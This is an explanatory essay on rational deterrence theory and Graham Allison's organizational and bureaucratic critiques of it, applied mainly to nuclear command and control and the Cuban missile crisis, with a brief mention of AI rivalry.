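# Organizations, accidents and the limits of rational deterrence theory, from nuclear weapons to AI

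## What does deterrence theory assume about the states it describes?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983) traces the broader idea of deterrence to Thucydides, in whose history of the Peloponnesian War an envoy from Corcyra promises the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate. But deterrence became central to military policy only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. The next year, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military establishment had until then existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

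In the 1950s and early 1960s, Brodie, Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and others built a theory on that conclusion. Many of them did this work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) consider the theory flawed in both logic and evidence, but they describe it as the conventional wisdom among scholars and officials.

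The theory centres on second-strike forces, which are nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. A country that keeps its bombers and missiles in the open can lose them all in one surprise raid. Submarines at sea, missiles in hardened silos and bombers already in the air are much harder to destroy. When two rivals both have such forces, each can do unacceptable damage to the other no matter who fires first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Schelling argued that peace depends on this mutual ability to strike back, not on equal numbers of weapons. Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, even argued in 1959 that it was in the United States' interest for the Soviet Union to have an invulnerable retaliatory force, because an enemy confident of surviving has less reason to shoot first.

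From the late 1960s, some scholars objected that organizations, rather than states, operate nuclear weapons. Air forces, navies, warning centres and launch crews guard the weapons, read the radar and carry out orders, and their routines and accidents may matter as much to the risk of nuclear war as any leader's calculations. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently begun to describe AI companies and governments as single players in a race or standoff, so the dispute now extends to AI.

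### One actor, one set of goals

Deterrence theorists assume that a state acts as a single rational agent, usually called a unitary rational actor. The clearest statement of this assumption comes from a critic, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who called it the rational policy model, or Model I, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). In this model, the nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of each alternative's consequences. It chooses the alternative whose consequences rank highest by its goals.

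Analysts who reason this way infer a nation's goals from its actions, assuming that each action served a goal. Allison's example is a 1960s newspaper puzzle about why the Soviet Union was spending heavily on missile defences while seeming to seek better relations with the United States. The two policies look contradictory only if one assumes that a single mind chose both. Allison still called this assumption a productive shorthand, which most analysts used without noticing.

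Schelling acknowledged that strategic theory assumes behaviour "motivated by conscious calculation of advantages", and that this calculation requires an explicit and consistent set of values. Allison pointed out that Schelling supported his claim that mutual second-strike forces keep the peace with two calculations rather than a survey of past cases. Schelling reasoned that a rational state might attack an enemy whose forces it could destroy, but that no rational state would attack an enemy certain to destroy it in return.

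Deterrence theory assumes that states are unitary and that they are rational, which are separate assumptions. A state whose dictator has total control of the armed forces might be unitary but irrational. A government of sensible people, each doing their job well, might still act in a way that none of them would have chosen. Zagare and Kilgour add that theorists of this school usually treat all states as alike and take the wish to attack for granted, so that only the cost of attacking varies.

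### The deterrence condition

The simplest version of the theory fits in one line of algebra. Let G be what an attacker gains if the victim does not retaliate, C what the attacker loses if the victim does, and r the probability of retaliation as the attacker judges it. Peace counts as zero. The expected value of attacking is then

(1 − r)G − rC

and deterrence holds when this is less than zero, which is to say when

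r > G/(G + C).

Vick gives an example where the gain (G) and the loss (C) are both 10. The threshold is then 0.5, so the attacker is deterred only if it thinks retaliation is more likely than not. In a nuclear war, the loss would far exceed the gain. If G is 1 and C is 99, the threshold drops to 0.01, and any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter. As C grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero. Much of theorists' confidence in nuclear weapons comes from this result, since even a damaged and unreliable retaliatory force seems to offer more than a 1% chance of retaliation.

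Vick had reservations about his arithmetic, because the numbers are invented and no leader in Washington or Moscow was known to calculate them. Psychologists had also found that most people treat a very small probability as zero, however terrible the outcome, which is why they are willing to fly. A state that wants to deter would therefore need to keep r well above the theoretical threshold under every form of attack an enemy might devise.

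There is a further difficulty in counting peace as zero. A state that holds its fire may be attacked anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, put this fear into the model. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave each side two options, Wait and Strike. Write N for the value of no war, F for the value of striking first, S for the value of being struck first, and q for the probability that the other side is about to strike. Waiting is worth (1 − q)N + qS and striking is worth F, so a rational state waits as long as

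q < (N − F)/(N − S).

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. Suppose, again using invented values, that no war is worth 0 and being struck first is worth −100. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, striking first might be worth −10, and the critical risk is 10%. If the enemy's submarines would survive and retaliate, striking first might be worth −90, and the critical risk rises to 90%. A rational leader might attack on thin evidence of a coming attack in the first case, but could wait and see in the second. Ellsberg noted that warning systems periodically produced such ambiguous evidence.

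In the model, extra weapons can also weaken deterrence. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Because the missiles were easy targets, they would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders would need less certainty that one was coming to prefer striking first.

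### Use that no leader chose

Both inequalities describe a decision. Neither contains a term for a warhead that detonates in an aircraft fire, a crew that launches without authority, or a retaliation against an attack that never took place. A leader may well give the order after a false alarm, but that leader believes that the war has already begun. A fuller account of the risk therefore has two parts:

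total risk = risk of chosen war + risk of unchosen use.

The sum is a simplification. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) builds its total from 14 interrelated scenarios. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly notes that accidents and misinformation can interact. A political crisis, for instance, gives leaders more reason to consider war and makes them more likely to believe a false alarm.

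The two risks can also move in opposite directions. Commanders who keep armed bombers in the air and missiles ready to fire within minutes make retaliation more certain, which raises r and discourages a deliberate attack. They also put more live weapons in motion and leave less time to check a warning. Suppose that higher readiness cuts the yearly risk of chosen war from 0.3% to 0.1% but raises the risk of unchosen use from 0.1% to 0.5%. Deterrence has improved, but the total risk has risen from 0.4% to 0.6%. In the simple model, a state gains nothing from further readiness once r is past the threshold, though Vick's point about neglected small probabilities is a reason to want some margin above it. How large a margin is worth having depends on how fast the risk of unchosen use rises with readiness, which can't be worked out from G and C because it depends on how forces operate day to day.

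Deterrence theorists did consider accidents. Schelling wrote of the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state presses an opponent by letting a crisis become dangerous in ways that neither side fully controls. Zagare and Kilgour report that classical theorists came to see accidental war as the gravest threat to peace because they thought deliberate war so unlikely. They add that these theorists favoured backup communications and opposed launch on warning (firing missiles on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed). Newer models include accidents formally. In *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025), military investments change how long a conventional war lasts and therefore how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is.

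The critics dispute the theorists' view of where safety comes from. Ellsberg conceded that some risk would remain even when the condition for deterrence held, because Soviet behaviour might be badly coordinated or subject to "unauthorized actions" by subordinates. But he expected this risk to shrink as war became less attractive, because leaders with more to lose would take more care to avoid accidents and false alarms. Allison records a similar proposition from the strategic literature, that second-strike forces make it less likely that one missile fired by accident will lead to a full exchange, because both sides know how destructive the exchange would be. Both arguments infer how forces will behave from the incentives of their leaders, so they hold only to the extent that leaders know what their forces are doing and can change it.

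Even attentive leaders want conflicting things from their nuclear forces, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. In his US Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained that deterrence requires high assurance that the weapons will always be usable, even after a devastating attack, while the consequences of a single detonation require equal assurance that nobody will ever use one by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A lock that requires a code protects against a rogue crew, but it may also disable the weapon if the people who hold the code are dead.

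The dilemma is clearest in pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if leaders are dead or cut off. An enemy then cannot disarm the country by killing its president. But Feaver and Geers observe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that a commander with this authority must have everything needed for a valid launch order, and could therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command. They report that up to seven senior American commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Feaver does not believe that the dilemma has a single best solution. Governments have to keep adjusting the balance as technology and their rivals change.

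### Organizations rather than irrational leaders

The best-known objections to deterrence theory came from psychology. Robert Jervis studied how statesmen misread one another's signals and intentions. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, listed four things that such theories generally assume about a state that might start a war: that it is instrumentally rational, that it takes risks to maximize gains, that domestic politics does not constrain it, and that it can tell correctly whether it is the challenger or the defender. They argued that case studies contradict all four. The assumption about domestic politics is not really psychological, but the psychological critics mostly looked for the weakness of deterrence in the minds of leaders.

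Sagan's organizational critique in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, supposes that government leaders intend to behave rationally. But it argues that powerful forces inside the country shape what they believe, which options reach them and how others carry out their decisions. Sagan describes the psychological critics as worried about leaders who lack intelligence or emotional stability. That description is rather narrow, since the misperceptions Jervis described are common among capable people, but the two critiques do differ. Even under a calm and well-informed president who would never start a nuclear war, a warning centre's routine could pass on a training exercise as a real attack, or an air force could place its bombers where one raid could destroy them.

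Sagan tests the theory's assumptions about states by asking what stable deterrence requires in practice. A state that gets the bomb first must not attack a rival that is still building one. Both sides must develop forces that can survive a first strike. Their arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Optimistic defenders of the theory, such as Kenneth Waltz, expect new nuclear states to meet these requirements because doing so is clearly in their interest. Sagan replies that military organizations have to meet them, and that the interests and habits of these organizations differ from those of the state as a whole.

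This way of thinking grew out of the study of firms and public offices. Herbert Simon argued in the 1940s and 1950s that people and organizations have bounded rationality, meaning that they cannot survey every option or foresee every consequence, so they simplify. They often "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He and James March showed how people who work in an organization come to see its categories as features of the world. Richard Cyert and March then described the firm as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their differences. These ideas apply to ordinary, competent organizations. Hundreds of people need fixed routines to act together, but those routines also make them slow to respond to anything the routines don't cover.

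John Steinbruner applied these ideas to nuclear strategy. In *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*, he recalled his astonishment that such an important doctrine rested on an idealized picture of human thought, when basic psychology suggested that people regularly violate it in everyday life. The title of his next major article, *Beyond rational deterrence* (Steinbruner, 1976), could also describe the whole line of work that followed.

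Three authors developed most of the organizational critique of deterrence theory. Allison expanded his 1968 paper into *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis first as rational choice and then as the result of organizational routines and bargaining among officials. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles, examined in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) whether the systems that carry warnings and launch orders could do what strategists expected of them. Scott Sagan searched the history of American nuclear forces for accidents and near-accidents, and wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the problems he found "were not the product of incompetent organizations" but reflected limits on how safe any organization can be.

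## What did Allison put in place of the single rational state?

Allison argued that a government is a collection of large organizations and competing officials, and that treating it as one mind, as Model I does, hides much of what causes an event. He did not argue that states are irrational. He proposed two further ways of explaining what governments do, Model II and Model III, to supplement Model I and sometimes replace it.

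Allison introduced his three models with a game of chess in which an observer sees the moves on a screen but not who makes them. Most people would assume, as in Model I, that one player is trying to win. After several games, an observer might notice that the king's rook, the bishop and their pawns keep attacking according to the same fixed plan. This would suggest Model II, in which a loose alliance of organizations each move their own pieces by standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for handling a type of situation. Black might also move a rook in a way that loses a knight for nothing but leaves the rook as the main guardian of the palace. A player who only wanted to win would not do this, but it makes sense under Model III, in which several players share control of the pieces and one of them wants a more important rook.

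| | Model I | Model II | Model III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A choice by the nation | An output of organizations | An outcome of bargaining among officials |
| Main concepts | Goals, options, consequences | Standard operating procedures, repertoires, each agency's priorities | Players, positions, power, channels for decisions |
| Pattern of inference | The nation did this, so it had a goal that this served | Organizations did this today, so they had a routine for something similar yesterday | The government did this, so bargaining among officials produced it |

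### How organizations produce government action

Model II starts from the division of labour. No leader can attend to every problem, so governments divide problems among agencies, giving diplomacy to one and defence to another. Each agency also needs some power to act on its share, or nothing would get done. Leaders get expert attention to each part of a problem, but they lose much of their control over what their agencies notice and how they respond.

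People in each agency come to see its part of the work as the most important. Recruitment, promotion and the information they receive all encourage this. US Air Force officers rose by serving the Air Force mission for years and worked mostly with other airmen, so Allison thought it predictable that the Air Force kept looking for new manned bombers. Agencies also usually try to stay above an acceptable level on several measures, such as staff, budget and share of military spending, rather than pursue a single goal. President Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force funding by about 4% but reduced its share of the total, and the Air Force's outburst puzzled civilian officials who had looked only at the increase. When such aims conflict, an agency usually deals with them one at a time, as problems come up.

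Allison compared the members of a large organization to a football team, whose players run a rehearsed play that the quarterback calls. Standard operating procedures make average performance better than if people approached every case afresh, but they often work badly in unusual cases. Complicated actions, such as fighting a battle, require a set of rehearsed procedures, which Allison called a program. An organization always has few programs, and leaders can choose among them but cannot substantially change one during a crisis. China's leaders could choose to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they had a trained army that could get there. Once they did, the soldiers fought by the army's existing routines.

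When no procedure fits, officials search narrowly for a new answer, looking first near the symptom and then near what they are already doing. They also avoid estimating the chances of many possible futures. Agencies agree on budgets and responsibilities with one another to keep their surroundings predictable, and they prepare for the remaining uncertainty with a few standard scenarios. The US Tactical Air Command, for example, designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and the need to support ground troops in Vietnam did little to change that scenario.

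Organizations learn slowly, and dramatic change usually follows a major crisis. In 1940, General George Marshall asked for a new branch of Army intelligence to evaluate information. The intelligence staff grew, but most of the new people went into its existing espionage programme.

Allison's best illustration of the whole process comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning. He also knew that Japan had changed its codes, that its embassies had orders to destroy code machines and secret papers, and that the local Japanese consul was burning documents. An analyst using Model I would expect the fleet to be at sea, aircraft on patrol, the warning centre staffed and the Army alerted. None of this happened, and the Navy behaved just as it had the day before.

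American forces in the Philippines then had nine hours' warning, but the air attack on them still succeeded. General Douglas MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers moved to a safer field, but this had not been done. Meanwhile, the Army kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do. Wohlstetter concluded that the defenders "had no capacity for responding to warning". This matters for nuclear deterrence because a state may receive good information about an attack but have no routine for using it.

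### Bargaining among officials

In Model III, the leaders themselves are divided, whereas Model II leaves room for a united group of leaders choosing among the options their agencies provide. The players are people in particular jobs, from the president and cabinet secretaries down to career officials, and sometimes members of Congress or the press. Each job brings certain powers and duties and strongly influences how its holder sees an issue, which Allison expressed with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". In the dispute over the B-36 bomber, for instance, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security while the secretary of the Air Force praised what it could do. Allison wrote that personality and past commitments also matter.

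These players face hundreds of issues at once, and each concentrates on the decision due that day. Established channels determine who takes part in a decision and at what stage. Sometimes one group gets its way. More often, the result is a compromise that nobody intended, further altered by misunderstandings and by issues raised too late. Model I analysts are therefore wrong to infer a government's purpose from its action.

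Allison also applied Model III to nuclear war. The probability of an attack depends on whether one could emerge from politics inside the attacking government, so an analyst needs to know who can order an attack and whether it would solve a problem for any of them. Allison used Pearl Harbor to answer believers in deterrence, who trust that nations do not commit suicide. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned that attack, expected victories for six months to a year and had no confidence in winning a war that lasted two or three years, but Japan attacked anyway. Allison found some hope in Model III, because the American and Soviet leaders each bore a responsibility for nuclear war that their subordinates did not share. Each might therefore see the other as a partner in preventing it and want a private way to talk.

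### The deterrence proposition

Allison's most important claim for deterrence theory belongs to Model II. He wrote that the probability of nuclear attack is "more sensitive to a number of organizational factors" than to the balance between the two sides' forces. That is, realistic changes in how organizations control and operate the weapons would alter the probability of attack more than realistic changes in the balance would. Allison offered no measurements, but he gave four reasons.

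At the most basic level, any nuclear attack consists of members of a missile unit firing rockets. It therefore matters who can physically launch them, which depends on locks and other mechanisms and on the procedures that crews follow. A theorist can't learn this from the number of missiles each side has.

Allison also pointed to alerts, in which leaders raise the readiness of their forces. An alert sets off programs that move weapons and people, and these programs affect both the chance of an accidental firing and how hard it is to stop. His other two reasons are that organizational repertoires determine which options leaders have, and that the training and deployment of forces, often settled years earlier, determine what a crisis looks like when it reaches them. Allison thought fighting over Berlin was more likely to start a nuclear war than most other scenarios, so the equipment and tactics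 of Soviet troops in East Germany were as important as the overall balance.

The algebra of deterrence gives the proposition some support. Once the chance of retaliation is well above the threshold on both sides, adding or removing a few hundred missiles should hardly affect a decision to attack, but a badly designed alert could still greatly raise the risk of weapons being used without anyone choosing to use them. The proposition is less convincing when one side's forces are vulnerable, because Ellsberg's critical risk then depends heavily on the balance. Even then, b and o are hard to separate, because whether bombers would survive depends partly on where an air force parks them.

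### The Tsar's choices in 1914

Allison took his historical example from the start of the First World War. He wrote that Tsar Nicholas II would have known he was choosing war if he had understood the organizational processes that full mobilization would set off. He added that the Tsar could only mobilize fully or not at all, because partial mobilization "was not an organizational option".

The record supports the claim about options, with a qualification. On 29 July 1914, the Tsar approved full mobilization, but that evening, after a telegram from the German Kaiser, he cancelled it and ordered the third option, mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals objected that they had no proper plan for this and that it would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany. The next day he gave in and ordered full mobilization. The general staff's pre-crisis plans had made the third option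 very risky, though not impossible.

The claim that the Tsar did not understand what he was doing is less well supported. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, among others, has argued that political leaders in 1914 broadly knew that general mobilization meant war. The Tsar's foreign minister told him that war had become unavoidable, and the Tsar spoke of the responsibility of sending thousands of men to their deaths. Military organization still affected the outcome, because the German war plan called for an attack in the west almost as soon as Germany mobilized. But the case is better evidence that organizations narrow leaders' choices than that leaders start wars without knowing it.

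### How much can a president control?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972) argued that Allison had greatly underrated the president, who chooses most of the important players, decides whose advice to hear and influences every agency's budget. An official who keeps disagreeing with the president can lose the job. Officials also often take positions that don't match their agency's interests. In 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military. And if governments mostly repeat their routines, sharp changes of policy such as President Nixon's opening to China are hard to explain.

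Krasner also objected on moral grounds. Voters can sensibly punish leaders only for what leaders control. If the bureaucracy produced the Vietnam War, then Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were its victims, and Krasner thought this excuse was far too convenient.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, discuss a related argument that Robert Art made in 1973. Art observed that senior officials often share an outlook and then have little to bargain over. The officials who decided to intervene in Korea and the Dominican Republic, for example, agreed that force was needed once they believed nothing less would achieve American aims. When advisers do disagree, the president is freer to choose among them.

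These objections are strong against Model III, at least for decisions that a president cares about, but weaker against Model II. Krasner accepted that agencies can set policy when the president is not paying attention, and he found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. Kennedy gave the Cuban missile crisis nearly all his time and still could not fully control his own forces. Krasner concluded that the danger had been greater than Kennedy knew, and he compared a nation in that position to a drunk on a cliff, who should stay well away from the edge. For nuclear weapons this is a large concession, because presidents rarely think about radar operators or launch crews, and much of the risk of nuclear use that no leader chose lies in how such people carry out their orders.

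Krasner's argument about responsibility shows that believing the bureaucracy is uncontrollable can have bad effects, but those effects are not evidence that the belief is false. Imperfect control also doesn't excuse a leader entirely. A president who orders an alert knowing that it may become uncontrollable is responsible for ordering it.

Later studies of other cases are consistent with both views. Kessler (2003), in *Military Intervention*, compared the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and found that in both countries organizations heavily structured the choice but the top leader dominated the final decision. Tallo (2025) describes controlling foreign policy officials as a dilemma for leaders. These officials provide expertise and continuity but can also obstruct a leader, so leaders adjust how much they include them and how tightly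 they control them. A leader who shuts an agency out may therefore lose its staff's expertise.

### Simple rules and complex behaviour

Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's project but thought he had specified his models too loosely. They sorted possible models by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. As Allison describes them, Models II and III could both belong to the class with several imperfectly rational decision-makers who have conflicting goals and incomplete information. If the two models make the same assumptions, a successful explanation is not evidence for one over the other.

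They also thought Allison had made Model I too easy to reject. His version largely ignores uncertainty and does not analyse how an opponent will respond. In a game between an inspector and a cheat, for instance, the cheat behaves if the inspector looks closely, but then the inspector would rather save the effort, which tempts the cheat again. The only stable solution is for both to act unpredictably. Perfectly rational states can therefore behave in ways that look confused, so an analyst should not assume that bureaucracy caused the apparent confusion.

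Their main objection to Model II concerns a step that Allison took almost without argument. He reasoned that organizations follow simple rules, so their behaviour must be simple and predictable. Bendor and Hammond showed that this does not follow, using a rule that sets each decision from the one before it:

x(t + 1) = 3.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)).

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293, and the values never settle down. The rule involves no chance, but its results look random. Chess, Allison's own metaphor, is another counterexample. It has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, and more possible games than anyone could ever play.

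Organizations can also do better than the people in them. For the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams develop the same key component independently. If each of n teams has a probability p of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four teams with even chances, this is about 94%, provided that nothing makes them all fail together. Herbert Simon, from whom Allison took much of Model II, had valued routines because they let people with limited attention do things that none could do alone. A navy could not have carried out a blockade without them, for example. Bendor and Hammond suggest that Allison saw routines mainly as obstacles because he was comparing organizations with a perfectly rational individual.

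The criticism is slightly unfair to Allison, who called his propositions tendencies and acknowledged that routines improve average performance. It does weaken his claim that the best prediction of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. But it should not reassure a leader who relies on nuclear forces. If simple procedures can combine to produce behaviour that nobody foresaw, a president could read every manual and still not know what the forces would do together in a crisis.

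### Could evidence refute the models?

*Class on Allison*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a more general problem. Any outcome could be the choice of a rational agent with suitable goals and beliefs, or a bargain among several such agents, so "nothing forces an organizational explanation." A defender of Model I could say that Kimmel thought an attack on Hawaii unlikely and sensibly saved his fuel and crews for later. Model II has the same weakness, since large organizations have so many procedures that an analyst can usually find one that fits the outcome.

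An analyst can test the models by committing to a prediction before looking at the outcome. If the only evidence for a goal is the act it is supposed to explain, the explanation is circular. A procedure written before the event is independent evidence. Model II then implies that people will tend to follow the procedure even when it works against their leaders' purpose, and the model fails if they drop the procedure as soon as it gets in the way. The Russian generals' objections in 1914 are independent evidence of this kind because they rested on existing plans. To test Model III, the analyst can predict officials' positions from their jobs before they speak. That prediction failed in Krasner's example of the two secretaries.

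According to Model I, a nation surrenders when the costs of fighting outweigh the benefits. Allison examined five surrenders and found that all of them came later than that. He predicted that North Vietnam would also surrender late, only after its leaders changed or power shifted among them. North Vietnam won the war, so nobody could test the prediction.

David Welch argued in 1992 that the evidence for Models II and III was weak. Hoyt (2000) lists Welch's article among several prominent critiques that appeared before Allison published the second edition of his book in 1999. Allison himself admitted in 1968 that few researchers had studied how government organizations behave, and he described Model II as expressing "more of the prospects than of the payoffs". Bendor and Hammond add that many of Allison's propositions do not follow logically from the models, so confirming one of them provides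 little support for the rest.

The same point partly protects the deterrence proposition, which can be true even if officials' jobs don't reliably predict their opinions. But nobody can test the proposition by counting nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states, because there have been none. Researchers can only check Allison's reasons against records of how people have handled nuclear weapons in crises, on alert and in ordinary service.

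## How well does Allison's account explain the Cuban missile crisis?

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. President Kennedy debated a response with a group of advisers known as the ExCom. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

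Allison chose this crisis because it should suit Model I better than almost any other event, since a few men deliberated in secret under an extreme threat. If organizations shaped events even here, they presumably matter more when leaders are paying less attention. His Model I account is quite persuasive. The ExCom considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest, but it left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a clash, and any clash would happen at sea near the United States, where the US Navy was far stronger.

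In the 1960s, Allison had to rely on memoirs, public testimony and interviews. In *James Blight on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Blight recalls that even basic information about Soviet decisions was almost entirely unavailable in the West. For the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) could use research in Soviet files and Kennedy's secret tapes of the meetings, which Zelikow, a historian, had helped transcribe. They conceded that the new evidence showed that several of the original explanations were wrong.

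### The late discovery

Recognizable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area of western Cuba on 17 or 18 September, but no U-2 photographed it until 14 October. Under Model I, the natural explanation is that the US government misjudged Soviet intentions and saw little reason to look. This explanation has some support, because on 19 September the heads of the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles to Cuba.

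Allison's Model II explanation was that the evidence was still on its way. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a large missile on 12 September, but the report reached headquarters on 21 September, two days after the estimate. Such reports usually took 9 to 12 days, and faster methods would have endangered the agents. Refugees also reported missiles, but they had been doing so since 1959, before the Soviet Union sent Cuba any arms. Shipping analysts noticed that two Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which implied a bulky cargo. But they knew the Soviet Union was short of ships, so its use of these two didn't strike them as odd.

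Later evidence mostly supports this part of the account. Allison and Zelikow trace two agents' reports that each took 11 days to reach readers at the CIA. One reached them on 18 September, the day before the estimate, so slow delivery was not the only problem. Analysts also had more than 800 refugee reports to sort through that month.

Allison's account of the U-2 flights has fared worse. He wrote that a committee of intelligence officials changed the planes' routes after a U-2 on loan to Taiwan was lost over China on 9 September. The planes were now to photograph Cuba from its edges and avoid the west, where anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready. But Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, shows from declassified files that Kennedy's closest advisers imposed the change. On 10 September, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave the committee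 half an hour to answer three questions, including whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. He cancelled the next overflight that afternoon. By evening he and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had got the CIA's acting director to accept four more cautious flights that avoided western Cuba. Kennedy approved them the next day.

Bundy and Rusk distrusted the CIA because they believed it had trapped Kennedy into the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected since August that missiles were coming, but he was on his honeymoon in France, and his deputy lacked the standing to resist. All this fits Model III better than Model II. The delay then grew because the CIA routinely called off any flight if forecasters expected more than 25% cloud. It was hurricane season, so the four flights took until 7 October.

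Allison also described a ten-day delay between a decision on 4 October to fly over western Cuba and the successful flight on 14 October. He attributed it to State Department caution and a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly. He also repeated speculation that an Air Force plane had tried on 9 October and lost engine power. Holland describes no failed flight, and in his account the meeting on 4 October led only to a study of alternatives to the U-2. On 9 October, Kennedy approved a single quick pass over western Cuba. Bad weather then kept the plane on the ground, and an Air Force pilot had to learn to fly the CIA's more powerful U-2. Allison and Zelikow say that the Air Force pilots had already trained, so it is unclear how much the change of pilots added to the delay. The two agencies were rivals, but political caution explains the first five days of the delay, and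 weather explains most of the rest.

Allison's 1968 paper said that Major Rudolph Anderson flew the U-2 on 14 October, but the pilot was Major Richard Heyser. Anderson was the pilot who died on 27 October. The 1999 edition corrects the error. *The "Milk Run" U-2 Mission*, a US Navy history, describes Heyser as one of only two Air Force pilots qualified on the CIA's version of the plane.

The second edition also gives routines more credit, which answers Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison treated them mainly as obstacles. Analysts kept a card file of suspicious sites in Cuba, and in the first days of October they used it to combine separate reports about San Cristóbal. The combined reports were a strong reason to send a plane there. The enlarged film from six flights on 17 October made a strip 100 miles long, and a team of photo analysts went through it in about a day. Holland argues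 that if the discovery had come about a week later, the first photographs would have shown missiles that were ready to fire. Kennedy might then have had much less time to think.

### The "surgical" air strike

Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first wanted a quick strike on the missiles alone. Under Model I, they gave up the idea because a strike would kill Russians, might bring Soviet retaliation against Berlin and would resemble Pearl Harbor. Allison thought the way the Air Force specified the option mattered as much. Its planners started from existing plans for attacking Cuba and arrived at as many as 500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). They ruled out a smaller attack because they classed the missiles as mobile. On 21 October, according to Allison, General Walter Sweeney of the Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90% effectiveness. Civilian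 experts later found that moving a missile took six days, and Allison wrote that the general's claim "was false".

The records confirm the 90% figure but not the rest of the story. In the official notes, Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offers to destroy 90% of the *known* missiles. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, gave the same figure at the Chiefs' own meeting that afternoon. Allison and Zelikow trace it to planners who used practice bombing results to work out how many aircraft would give a 90% chance of destroying a target. A much higher chance required far more aircraft.

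The plan assigned six aircraft to each launcher. Suppose that each aircraft had an independent 32% chance of destroying it, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.32)⁶ ≈ 0.90.

If an attack had a 90% chance of destroying each of 32 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.9³², or about 3%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% would take twelve aircraft per launcher, and the chance of destroying all 32 would still be only about 72%. A president who wanted every missile gone would therefore have reason to hesitate even with the larger force.

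American analysts had also located only about 30 of the roughly 48 missiles on the island, according to the notes. Destroying 90% of the missiles they had located would have removed 27 and left about 21, though many of these would not have been ready to fire. The CIA did not know where the warheads were either. Research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, shows that its best guess during the second week of the crisis was wrong.

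By 25 October, the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, could tell Kennedy that a small number of aircraft had "a fair chance" of destroying the missiles. Allison was right that civilians had questioned the Air Force's assumptions by then. But low-flying planes had also photographed the sites in detail, which they could not do while the discovery was secret, and fighters had moved to Florida to guard against retaliation. The 90% estimate was therefore reasonable when Taylor gave it. The Air Force had also done more than reuse an old plan. Kennedy had asked for a study of a pinpoint attack in August, and in September Sweeney's command practised bombing a model of the aircraft shelters at Cuban airfields.

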